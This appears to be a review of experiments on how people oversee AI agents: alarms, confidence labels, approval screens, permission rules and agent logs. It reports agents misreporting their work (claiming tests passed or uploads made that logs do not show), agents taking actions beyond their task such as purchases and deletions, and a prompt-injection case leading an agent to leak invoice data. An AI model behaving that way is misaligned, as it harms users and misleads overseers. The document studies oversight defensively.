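Most simulators also give people little else to do. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe how Skraaning and Jamieson tested licensed nuclear operators in a more realistic setting. When information about the automation appeared beside the equipment it controlled, operators responded faster to problems and reported a lower workload. In a later experiment, separate screens displayed the activities of an agent that ran the whole plant. Operators with these screens noticed fewer faults and verified less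 information, perhaps because the screens drew their attention away from the plant. An attachment in its own panel could also distract a reviewer from the command.

Professionals can still benefit from transparency. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Task Performance*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) tested 34 ship's navigators with a collision-avoidance system. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected the navigators' situation awareness and performance but not their workload.

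### Checking the data behind an alarm

Operators can judge a warning much better if they can check it against the facts. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) measured the difference in four experiments with 256 students, who worked in the control room of a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system showed a red light for each container it classed as faulty and a green light for the rest. Participants could send the container for reworking or let it pass, and meanwhile did sums to order chemicals. The researchers varied how often faults occurred, so that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms were genuine, depending on the group.

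In the first experiment, participants had no way to check whether an alarm was genuine. In the second half, the group in which 10% of alarms were genuine acted on about 16% of them. Across the three groups in which at most half of the alarms were genuine, 16 of 35 people ignored more than 90% of alarms. When people ignore alarms because many have been false, researchers call it the cry-wolf effect.

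In the second experiment, 80 new participants could open an image that always correctly showed whether the container was faulty. A check took about eight seconds, during which they could not order chemicals. Even so, checking was the most common response to an alarm in every group except the 90% group. In the 10% and 30% groups, nobody ignored more than nine alarms in ten.

Manzey and colleagues report the share of correct decisions, not separate rates of misses and false alarms, but that share limits how high both rates could be. In the 10% group, participants who could check made the right decision on 98% of alarms, so they got about two wrong in every 100. Ten of those 100 alarms were genuine, so participants missed at most two of the ten faulty containers, catching at least 80% of them, and needlessly reworked at most two of the 90 good ones. Participants who had nothing to check could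 not tell genuine alarms from false ones, so by acting on 16% of alarms they would have caught only about 16% of the faults behind those alarms.

People did worse when the alarms were more reliable. In the 70% group, participants made the right decision about only 82% of alarms, because they followed many without checking. Since they rarely ignored an alarm, most of their errors were probably needless reworking.

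The checking rule from the maze studies predicts that people will check less when they are already fairly sure of the answer. These participants did so when 90% of alarms were genuine, but not when 90% were false. The payment rules penalised ignoring a genuine alarm and acting on a false one equally, so money can't explain the difference. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the first error feels worse. It is encouraging that people kept checking when most alarms were false, because most flags may concern harmless actions. But even the least reliable alarms in the experiment were right 10% of the time, and flags may be right far less often.

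Checking also reduced the number of chemical orders participants completed. In the groups where at most half of the alarms were genuine, participants who could check completed about 61 orders per block, compared with 75 in the first experiment. Each order earned 1.5 points, while a check in the 10% group gained only 0.4 points on average, because it turned a two-point loss into a two-point gain one time in ten.

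In the third experiment, a check took about 14 seconds, and participants checked only slightly less often. The fourth experiment kept the eight-second check but added another task, which reduced checking more. Participants in the 10% group ignored many more alarms, and three of the 12 ignored over 90%. Those in the 70% group followed most alarms without checking. Reviewers who handle flags during other work may likewise skip checks they would otherwise make, even ones that take only a few seconds.

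One look at the image settled the question, but one check won't always settle a question about an agent's action. A reviewer could search the scheduler's settings for the storage folder's name and find nothing, even though the nightly job uses the folder, because the job runs a script that refers to it by another name.

If operators have no way to check an alarm and a miss would be serious, Manzey and colleagues recommend giving them binding instructions instead of a choice. They cite airliner collision alerts, which pilots must obey. Without further evidence, people can't make more correct decisions than they would by obeying all alarms or ignoring them all, depending on how reliable the alarms are. A reviewer who sees only a flag, and knows nothing else about the action, is in much the same position.

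### Numbers, hedges and named sources of doubt

A flag could show the uncertainty in a forecast as a number ("70% sure"), a phrase ("somewhat confident") or a reason for doubt, such as a missing record, an unfamiliar tool or conflicting evidence.

Tatasciore and colleagues paired verbal confidence labels with numbers, teaching participants in training that "highly confident" meant 90% and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. The researchers made the labels exactly accurate by arranging for 45 of every 50 highly confident recommendations to be correct, and 30 of every 50 somewhat confident ones. Yet the labels brought no overall benefit, with average sensitivity at 1.98 with them and 1.99 without.

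Participants agreed more readily when the Recommender was labeled highly confident, but the label did not change how well they told correct plans from wrong ones. They rejected 74% of wrong plans and accepted 87% of correct ones when it was somewhat confident, compared with 64% and 91% when it was highly confident. They also decided 1.7 seconds faster when it was highly confident.

The results imply that participants made the right choice on about 88% of missions with highly confident recommendations, slightly below the 90% they would have scored by accepting every plan unread. On the somewhat confident missions, they scored about 82%, compared with 60% for accepting everything. But these scores treat approving a bad plan and rejecting a good one as equally serious errors. If an unsafe approval could do serious damage, a label that lowers the share of bad plans caught from 74% to 64% is dangerous.

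The researchers warn that confidence labels cause trouble when the automation's estimate of its own reliability is wrong, for example because the automation lacks some information. A simulation that has no information about the scheduler could produce a "highly confident" forecast for the folder, which would make the reviewer less likely to look for the problem.

The researchers had also expected a "somewhat confident" label to prompt people to check the bar graphs, so that the full display would help most on missions with that label. They found no sign of this. The label made participants slower and more sceptical, but no better at finding the error.

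In 2017 and 2019, Bartlett and McCarley tested other ways of showing certainty in a simple task, according to a summary by Tatasciore and colleagues. People judged whether an image contained more blue or more orange dots, with help from a decision aid that expressed its certainty as a numerical rating, as odds such as 39 to 1, or as a percentage. None of these formats improved people's use of the aid.

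Graded warnings seem to help more when people are busy. *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments* (Wiczorek and Manzey, 2014) compared ordinary alarms with graded alarms, which indicate how likely a fault is. Graded alarms are meant to stop people from ignoring alarms or wasting time checking all of them. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, the graded alarms had benefits, possibly because people with other tasks have less time to verify an alarm and rely more on its grading.

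A confidence display also helped pilots in a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter on aircraft icing. Pilots who saw how confident the system was in each case followed wrong advice less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But low-confidence advice was right just 25% of the time, so pilots could do well by always rejecting it, as some said they did. The same strategy would work badly for actions flagged because a simulation is uncertain about them, if most of those actions are harmless.

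The evidence on naming sources of uncertainty comes from the vehicle simulator experiments. Tatasciore and colleagues describe displays that note, for example, that fog's effect on a vehicle's speed is uncertain. Mercado and colleagues used this kind of information, as did Stowers and colleagues in a 2020 experiment. It shows which part of the forecast to doubt, but not the probability that the plan is wrong. Together with a full display, it can help people accept more correct plans.

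People may not like seeing this uncertainty. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016) evaluated a similar interface and found that usability appeared to fall when the display included uncertainty, although operators performed better and relied more on key parts of the interface. *Effects of Agent Transparency on Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that adding uncertainty did not further increase operators' trust. Neither result is a reason to avoid naming the source, because a flag should help reviewers decide well even if they find it less pleasant to use.

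We don't know whether naming the source of uncertainty works better than giving a number or a hedge. The vehicle simulators showed the source together with reasoning and forecasts, and the experiments on confidence labels didn't name one. The simulator operators also couldn't look anything up to resolve the doubt about the fog, whereas a reviewer can open the job scheduler. The alarm experiments suggest that many reviewers would do so if it took only a few seconds, but those participants had just one place to look and needed no message to find it. A direct test would give comparable groups of reviewers the same flags and the same chance to check, but tell one group "70% sure", another "this forecast may be wrong" and a third "no access to the job scheduler".

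## Experiments on approving a single agent action

Hossain and colleagues ran the closest thing so far to a direct test of how attachments to an agent's approval requests affect reviewers' decisions. They asked four groups of people to approve or deny the same requests, and varied how much information each group saw. The fullest version was the Cumulative Consent Ledger, an approval screen they designed that links the proposed action to relevant earlier steps.

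### The invoice case

The ledger targets harm that builds up over several steps. For example, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent then reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has hidden instructions (prompt injection), which cause it to copy raw invoice rows into a file. When the agent asks to send the file to the auditor, every part of the request passes inspection, but sending it would violate the user's limit.

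Hossain and colleagues distinguish local violations from cumulative ones. A reviewer can recognise a local violation, such as a payment to a prohibited recipient, from the action and its arguments. To recognise a cumulative violation, the reviewer must connect the action to earlier steps. Highlighting the recipient's name would therefore help a reviewer catch the prohibited payment but not a cumulative violation.

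### Four versions of the same request

Four principles guided the ledger's design. The screen should quote the user's restriction word for word. It should show the exact tool, file and recipient, and require a new check if any of them changes after the review. It should show the combined consequence of the action and its history in one place. It should link every claim to the events that support it and mark any missing evidence.

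In the invoice case, the user's instruction appears at the top of the screen. Below it, the file's history appears next to the details of the proposed transfer. Just above the buttons, a statement begins "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and adds that the agent would send it to the approved auditor. The statement doesn't call this a violation, so reviewers have to compare it with the instruction themselves. They can open the two events the statement is based on.

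When approving an action, it is safer to rely on text the harness writes from the recorded action than on the agent's own description. A mistaken or hijacked agent can misdescribe what it is about to do, but it can't change the record of the call that will run. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) applies a similar idea in a rule for builders that an approval request should show the harness's own reason first.

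Of the other three versions, one showed only the request and a short description. Another added the exact arguments. The third also added the user's instruction and a complete log of the agent's steps in time order. The ledger contained exactly the same facts as this log, so a difference between the two would come from how the screen arranges the evidence. The study can't separate the effect of the instruction from that of the log, because it introduced them together.

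The 80 participants were volunteers recruited through social media, and 20 of them saw each version. After two practice trials, each person decided on six harmful and six harmless requests, for a total of 960 decisions. The scenarios covered email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and the longest had 12 steps. The paper doesn't report whether participants were randomly assigned to versions.

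### Fewer unsafe approvals

The workload scores in the table come from a standard questionnaire on how demanding a task felt, and a higher score means more demanding.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| Plus exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
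| Plus instruction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Reviewers with only a short description approved more than half of the harmful requests. Adding the exact arguments lowered that share by about 12 points, adding the instruction and log lowered it by another 11, and the ledger's arrangement lowered it by 8. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving reviewers more facts. The total drop of 31 points is about five standard errors if decisions are treated as independent. Decisions by the same reviewer are not independent, but accounting for that would hardly make chance a plausible explanation for a drop this large.

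The effect of the last step, from log to ledger, is much less certain. After adjusting for task type, workflow length, trial order, and differences between people and scenarios, the researchers estimated that unsafe approvals were 7.9 points lower with the ledger, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The ledger may have prevented many unsafe approvals, or none. If the true difference is 7.9 points, the study would have needed about 45 people per version for an interval that just excludes zero, and would still have missed the effect about half the time.

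Approvals of harmless requests also fell. The adjusted difference between log and ledger was only 1.7 points, but the interval runs from a loss of 10.9 points to a gain of 7.5, so Hossain and colleagues don't claim that the ledger leaves legitimate work unharmed.

People decided about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, though they found the ledger no less demanding. Both took at least twice as long as the short description and felt much harder. The ledger seems to save reviewers some of the work of piecing the history together, but they still have to read it.

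Participants also answered questions about what was happening more accurately, getting 57% right with the short description, 68% with the arguments, 77% with the log and 82% with the ledger. Their confidence matched their accuracy better too, which matters because a reviewer who is confidently wrong has no reason to look further. The Brier score, the average squared gap between how sure people said they were and whether they were right, fell from 0.210 with the short description to 0.143 with the ledger. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and right scores 0.

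The paper also reports unsafe approvals by type of request. The types overlap, since a cumulative violation can also occur in a 12-step workflow.

| Kind of harmful request | Approved with log | Approved with ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Local violation | 10 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| Cumulative violation | 29 of 80 | 22 of 80 |
| In a 12-step workflow | 20 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
| Dependent on a chain of several steps | 7 of 30 | 7 of 30 |

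The ledger showed no advantage when the harm depended on a chain of steps, the kind of case where it should be most useful. The researchers suspect that one sentence is too short to explain how data passed through several files, and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step account instead. With only 30 decisions per version, the equal counts don't rule out a moderate benefit.

### Better judgement and stricter judgement

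The paper reports accuracy but not sensitivity or the criterion, though its counts are enough to calculate both. The table also applies each version's rates to 1,000 requests, of which ten (1%) are harmful.

| What the request showed | d' | c | Catches per 1,000 requests | False rejections per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 1.26 | 0.75 | 4.5 | 83 |
| Plus exact arguments | 1.45 | 0.56 | 5.7 | 99 |
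| Plus instruction and log | 1.60 | 0.35 | 6.8 | 124 |
| Ledger | 1.77 | 0.19 | 7.6 | 140 |

With more evidence, reviewers were better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and they also refused more readily. The higher d' (sensitivity) explains part of the fall in c (response criterion), but not all of it, because false rejections rose from 10 to 17 of 120 harmless requests.

Greater strictness could account for about two-fifths of the improvement among reviewers who saw the ledger. They refused 14.2% of harmless requests and caught 76% of harmful ones, while reviewers who saw only the short description caught 45% of harmful ones. If the reviewers with only the short description had also refused 14.2% of harmless requests, with their d' unchanged at 1.26, they would have caught about 57% of the harmful ones. The rest of the improvement required better judgement. In the vehicle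 simulator, by contrast, fuller displays led people to accept more correct plans but not to catch more of the wrong ones.

These estimates are rough. Even if all decisions are treated as independent, the rise in d' from 1.26 to 1.77 has a standard error of about 0.28, so chance could just about explain it. Chance could easily explain the smaller differences between neighbouring versions. The evidence that reviewers approved fewer harmful requests is stronger than the evidence that they distinguished them better from harmless ones.

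### When harmful requests are rare

With the ledger, reviewers caught 37 more harmful requests than with the short description and wrongly rejected only seven more harmless ones, but half of the requests in the study were harmful, which favors the ledger. If only 1% of requests were harmful, the same rates would give about three more catches and 58 more false rejections per 1,000 requests. The ledger would then be worthwhile only if approving a harmful request were more than about 19 times as bad as rejecting a harmless one. With either version, about 19 of every 20 rejections would block harmless work.

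If the median times are typical, the ledger would add 17 seconds per request, or almost five hours per 1,000 requests. That is about an hour and a half of extra reviewing for each additional harmful action caught. The time is well spent on an action that could wipe out a company's data, but few people would accept the delay for a coding agent's routine commands. A screen like the ledger therefore makes most sense for a small number of flags that a check has already picked out.

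The rates would probably be different in real use. Participants had good reason to read closely because they met several harmful requests in the first few minutes. Under the checking rule from the maze studies, they would have far less reason to do so if only 1% of requests were harmful. They also had nothing at stake, since a false rejection didn't stop their own work and an unsafe approval didn't expose their data. Real users might read more carefully because they have something to lose, or less carefully because they want the agent to finish.

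*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, which means they refuse 7% in everyday use. Anthropic's announcement about auto mode gives a slightly higher approval rate of 97%. If 1% of requests were harmful, reviewers refusing at the study's rates would refuse 9% of requests with the short description and 15% with the ledger. Suppose instead that they kept the sensitivity they had in the study but refused only 7% of harmless actions. In 1,000 requests, they would then catch 4.1 of the ten harmful actions with the short description and 6.2 with the ledger, with about 69 false rejections in both cases. On these assumptions, the ledger would still be useful, but reviewers using it would approve nearly four in ten harmful actions.

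Hossain and colleagues also didn't publish an analysis plan before they collected the data. They describe the results as exploratory and call for studies that vary how often requests are harmful.

### Only correct consequence statements

Hossain and colleagues assumed in their study that the ledger's statements were true. In use, the statements depend on a monitor that tracks which files the agent made from which others. In the paper's tests, the monitor missed or could not judge about one violation in ten. If reviewers with the ledger approved every harmful request that the monitor failed to recognise, and otherwise did as well as in the study, they would approve about 32% of harmful requests. That is almost exactly the share that people approved with the plain log, so a modest error rate could cancel the ledger's advantage. The researchers call for an experiment with deliberately wrong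 or incomplete statements to find out whether reviewers would notice the problems.

The ledger's statements also differ from a simulation's forecasts because they combine events that a recorder has already captured. In the storage folder case, a ledger could list the agent's search of the project's code next to the instruction that the nightly reports must keep running. But if no recorded step shows that the nightly job reads the folder, the ledger can't show it, and the reviewer would need to know what evidence is missing. The researchers suggest that when the monitor can't reach a verdict, it could pass the request to a person and state the missing evidence, which would be an uncertainty source. They haven't tested this on people. None of the four versions included the agent's rationale or a monitor's reason for refusing.

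Wu and colleagues tested a language model, rather than a person, as the approver. Showing it a command's predicted effects reduced harm but not the blocking of harmless commands, while showing it the effects observed by first running the command in an isolated copy of the workspace reduced both. Because no people took part, the results are only weak evidence of how a human reviewer would interpret either kind of report.

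### The same description in three arrangements

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) kept the wording of the requests the same and changed the arrangement around them. In this preregistered experiment, 113 participants from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, including email, an airport trip and the paperwork afterwards. Eleven actions were necessary for the tasks, and the other seven went beyond them, such as reading bank transactions, buying a $25 lounge pass or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

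One group decided on every action. For another group, a language model allowed eight actions automatically and passed ten to the participants for a decision, including all seven that went too far. The third group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. All three groups saw the same plain-language descriptions of the actions, which named the data, recipient or amount involved.

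People who decided on everything approved 40.3% of the requests that went beyond the task. The figure was 46.1% with the model's screening and 66.8% with people's own rules. The 66.8% isn't directly comparable because people who had chosen "never" for deletions, for example, didn't see those requests, which left more permissive people to decide on them. Counting the actions that the rules allowed or blocked automatically, 60% of the overreaching actions still went ahead in this group. After adjustment, this group blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of them than the group that decided on everything (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). Yan assigned later recruits only to the group with its own rules, so the groups were not fully randomised.

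Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. It is unclear why they then approved so much. Perhaps people who write their own rules feel that those rules already protect them.

The group that had the model's screening most resembles people who review flagged actions. Seven of the ten requests it saw were overreaching, compared with seven of 18 for the group that decided on every request. A reviewer who knew this should refuse more often. These participants presumably didn't know how selective the model was, and they approved slightly more often, although the difference could be due to chance. Being flagged doesn't seem to have been enough to make an action look suspicious.

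People who decided on every action refused about 60% of the overreaching actions and 6% of the necessary ones (d' = 1.81, c = 0.66). With only a plain description and about eight seconds per action, they were about as sensitive as reviewers who had the ledger in the ledger study, probably because the problem was visible in the request. A reviewer who remembers the task can tell that nobody asked for a lounge pass, but can't tell from a file name that the file contains raw invoice rows. When the harm is visible in the request, a short description can be enough, and the full history would only slow the reviewer down.

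An action can also go beyond the task without doing harm. Of the participants who decided on every action, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many users would welcome. Excluding that call, they approved 32% of the overreaching actions, with rates ranging from 21% for a public post about the trip to 35% for several actions, including reading private messages.

### Choices other than allow and refuse

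An approval request can also give the reviewer different answers to choose from. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents ConLeash, a system that offers permissions with limits. When an agent is about to email a report, the user can choose which files it may attach and who may receive them, and the system asks again if a later email falls outside those limits. An ordinary "always allow" button would permit every later email, whatever its contents.

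Sixteen people used both kinds of request, with the order balanced. They chose a standing permission in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13.3% with ordinary buttons, and 15 of the 16 preferred ConLeash. Before the study, only three said they read approval prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "always allow" just to make prompts go away. If people will grant standing permissions anyway, a limited one does less damage. But these figures don't measure whether people chose correctly. A user who let the agent delete anything in the server's data directory would never see a flag about the storage folder, because the deletion would fall within the permission's limits.

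A larger 2026 experiment, *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues), tested warnings rather than approval requests. In it, 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had compromised. Most didn't notice anything wrong. More people noticed when an alert interrupted their work than when they saw a single notice at the start, but even with the alert only about a quarter did. The paper's text and results table give different group sizes, so the exact differences between warnings are unreliable. People who missed the problem often said they had been concentrating on the task. An agent's own user faces this difficulty more than someone whose only job is to review its actions.

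## Experiments on finding errors in an agent's record of steps

No workflow in the ledger study had more than 12 steps, but agents often take many more. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, studied 5,115 coding sessions and found a median of 59 actions per session. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that in 72% of failed agent runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the failure. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. Human reviewers might do better, but only if they find that evidence among everything else in the record.

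### Small errors in a long list

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three Microsoft Research studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and lists its steps as it works. The list contains the plan, each action with the reason for it, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots.

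In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a pizza in an online cart, collect a website's tuna appetiser recipes, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Participants could change the plan or take over the browser at any time. Among runs that did not hit time limits or technical faults, the result was wrong in 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 recipe lists and 10 of 12 aquarium calculations.

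Most of the mistakes were small. In six of the aquarium runs, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none got to the right answer. In the failed pizza order, the log recorded three items as added, but the cart held only two. The participant read the log and believed it, and reading it more closely wouldn't have revealed the error.

Participants found the list wordy and repetitive. Several looked mainly at the final result, or opened the list only if the result seemed odd. One noticed that the agent was using an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway. The checking rule from the maze studies predicts this behavior, since a long record makes each check take more effort.

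### A flowchart, citations and a checklist

The second study tested three shorter summaries, which the researchers made by hand for tasks the agent had already finished. The flowchart showed the main actions in order. The citation version explained the answer in a short text, with links to screenshots. The checklist gave the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family would bring no guests.

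Participants decided whether the agent's answer was correct, and could still open the full list of steps. They judged two wrong answers and one right answer with each summary. The counts in the table were calculated from the paper's percentages.

| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 391 s |
| Citations | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 390 s |
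| Checklist | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 525 s |

Sensitivity (d') was about 1.1 with the flowchart, 1.0 with citations and 2.1 with the checklist. People caught more errors with citations than with the flowchart, but they also doubted more right answers, so they were probably no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The checklist's advantage is uncertain because each summary was used with different tasks, and the checklist's may have been easier. A difference of six answers could also be due to chance.

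Participants' reasons are more informative than the counts. Those who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct." A flowchart encourages this kind of judgement because it can show that the agent looked up reviews for each of six hikes without showing whether it read them correctly. The mere presence of evidence also reassured several people, some of whom hadn't opened all the screenshots behind it.

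Yet people also struggled without the process. Some found the checklist disconnected from what the agent had done. Participants went back to the full list eight times when using the checklist, four times with the flowchart and twice with citations. On average, they ranked the full list as their least preferred display, but the eight who were also asked which display would best help them check an answer ranked it first.

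### Faster checks and misplaced confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues put the checklist, a short summary and highlighted passages next to the full list of steps. Selecting a requirement took the reader to the text and screenshot that supported it. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with this combined design and four with the standard list. Half of the answers were wrong.

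Accuracy rose from 35 correct judgements out of 48 (72.9%) to 37 (77.1%). The paper doesn't report which judgements improved, but readers can work that out from its averages.

| | Standard list | Combined design |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 s | 230 s |
| Confidence when catching a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
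| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

People caught the same number of errors with both displays. The gain came entirely from two fewer rejections of correct answers. Similarly, fuller displays in the vehicle simulator helped people accept correct plans but not reject wrong ones.

The researchers report these differences as Hedges' g, which expresses a difference between two averages in standard deviations:

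g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / SD

M₁ and M₂ are the two averages, SD is the typical spread of the scores, and J is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When people accepted a wrong answer, their confidence was 1.18 points higher with the combined design. Dividing this difference by a spread of about 1.35 and applying the correction gives a g of 0.85.

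With so few participants, each estimate is compatible with a wide range of true effects. For accuracy, g is 0.18, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 0.94, so the design could have made people moderately less accurate or much more accurate. For the time taken to catch an error, g is −0.65, with an interval from −1.54 to 0.12, so the saving of 41 seconds is likely but not certain. The interval for confidence in missed errors runs from 0.01 to 1.88, barely excluding zero. It was calculated as if the 22 ratings were independent, but some came from the same people, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

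With the standard list, people were 1.4 points less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so a company could have sent low-confidence approvals to a second reviewer. With the combined design, the difference disappeared. If this effect on confidence is real, low ratings would no longer have picked out the mistakes.

One likely cause is the marks beside the requirements. A green check mark meant that the agent had met the requirement, a yellow question mark that this was unknown, and a red cross that the evidence contradicted it. The researchers assigned the marks by following the agent's reasoning, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the reader saw a green check mark. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that these highly visible marks may have raised confidence, but they didn't test a version without them.

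For the storage folder, such a checklist might have two lines, "frees space" and "nightly reports keep running". The second line would get a green check mark if the marks copied the agent's conclusion that nothing uses the folder. Marks based on the recorded steps would instead put a yellow question mark there, because no step looked at the scheduler. The question mark would briefly show reviewers the source of the uncertainty.

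Participants could also use the web freely, and many redid the task. This may have hidden a difference between the displays, since someone who redoes the task hardly needs either of them. Others checked whatever was easiest to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed an error elsewhere.

### What agents leave out of their own reports

The researchers wrote the summaries in these studies, but in everyday use the agent usually writes its own. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared such reports with the logs of the sessions they described. The reports mentioned an average of 9.4% of the agent's actions. Any summary of a long log has to omit most of it, so the figure alone isn't alarming. Claims that the logs didn't support are more worrying. In one report, the agent wrote "All tests pass", but the log showed only searches through the test files and no test run. In another, the agent claimed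 to have uploaded its changes to a shared server, but the log contained no upload.

The pair also compared the order of actions in each report with the agent's original plan and with the log. When the agent had followed its plan, the report tended to match the log. The further the agent had departed from the plan, the more the report resembled the plan (a correlation of 0.55). The measure is coarse because a typical report contained only four claims, but it suggests why a reasonable-looking process is weak evidence. The report may describe a sensible plan that the agent didn't follow, and a reader who has only the report can't tell.

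The study did not establish how often the reports were false. A language model judged whether the log supported each claim, but it agreed with a human check on only 56% of claims. When they disagreed, the model had usually accepted a claim that the human check found unsupported. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion from the model's judgments.

### Questions that tell people where to look

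Two other studies suggest that long records can be made much easier to use. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, tested a visual display of a coding agent's steps with 20 people. Each person answered ten multiple-choice questions about recorded sessions, five with the display and five with the agent's ordinary text log. With the display, they got 95% right and took 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds with the log. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports a similar rise in accuracy, from 80% to 93%, and faster answers in a study of eight people.

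The difference in tasks probably explains much of the contrast with the Microsoft results. Yan and colleagues asked participants what the agent had done, where an error was or what had caused it, so those asked to locate an error already knew there was one. Participants in the Microsoft studies had to decide whether anything was wrong, and an error could be in any step. A clearer layout seems to help people answer a specific question about the record, but not work out what to look for.

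### Defects that pass the tests

Programmers can often check an agent's work better by running the code than by reading the agent's log. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with solutions written by a coding agent. On two tasks, the agent's code was correct. On two, it had a defect that made a set of basic tests fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. On the other two, it had a silent defect, which the same tests didn't detect. The instructions stated that code could pass the tests without meeting every requirement.

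One task was to add up the charges on each gym member's account. The silent defect made the program ignore refunds instead of subtracting them. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose this, because the total should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge wouldn't expose it.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The other 43 got through for different reasons.

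| How far the participant got | Defects missed |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Made only general checks, such as asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but an unrelated one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

Few people skipped checking altogether, but in two-thirds of the misses they never tested any specific way the code could be wrong. A reviewer can refuse a flagged action without repairing it, so for flags the last four would count as catches, which would raise the rate to 32 of 71, or 45%.

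Participants didn't realise how much they had missed, rating their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 after 34 of the 43 misses (79%). On average, they were barely less confident after missing a defect than after fixing one. Time was a better guide to whether they had succeeded. They spent a mean of 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 on those they missed. Working more slowly may have helped them find defects, but they also needed time to fix the ones they found, so the difference doesn't show that making reviewers wait would help them catch more.

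After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done. In the second half they fixed 51% of silent defects, up from 28% in the first. They made extra checks about as often as before, but more of those checks led them to recognise the defect. Their confidence barely changed. Practice may account for some of the gain. Reviewers of agents also rarely get such feedback.

A visible failure may also make people more alert, perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible one, but one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second group had only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. If it holds for flags, an obviously harmful request would make a reviewer more attentive to the next one, but the effect would fade during the long runs of harmless requests that reviewers usually see.

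The 39% is also an average over very different defects. Nine of 12 people fixed the refund problem, but only one of 12 noticed that a scheduling program merged back-to-back classes into one. The study also included correct solutions, but the paper doesn't report how often people broke them while looking for faults, so sensitivity can't be calculated from its results.

### Watching an agent on manipulative web pages

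Reviewers may also follow an agent's steps as they happen. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using pages with dark patterns, designs that steer people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, such as a pre-ticked box agreeing to share their data. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone. For another eight, they watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's browser agent, and could let the recording run to signal approval or skip it to signal disagreement. Each of the 16 tasks contained a different kind of dark pattern.

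Averaged over the 16 tasks, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time alone and 85% of the time when watching the agent. The paper's text reports an improvement in 14 tasks, but its table shows an improvement in ten, no change in four where everyone had already succeeded, and a decline in two.

Some of this success may be due to Operator. In an earlier phase of the study, it had avoided 11 of the manipulations by itself and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Those five cases are the most like flagged actions, because the agent left the decision to a person.

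| Manipulation | Avoided alone | Avoided when watching |
|---|---|---|
| Box already ticked | 33% | 80% |
| Confusing question | 45% | 82% |
| Pressure to disclose personal data | 25% | 50% |
| Important information hidden | 20% | 33% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40% | 25% |

On average, people avoided 33% of these five manipulations when working alone and 54% when watching the agent. Each figure is based on only about a dozen people.

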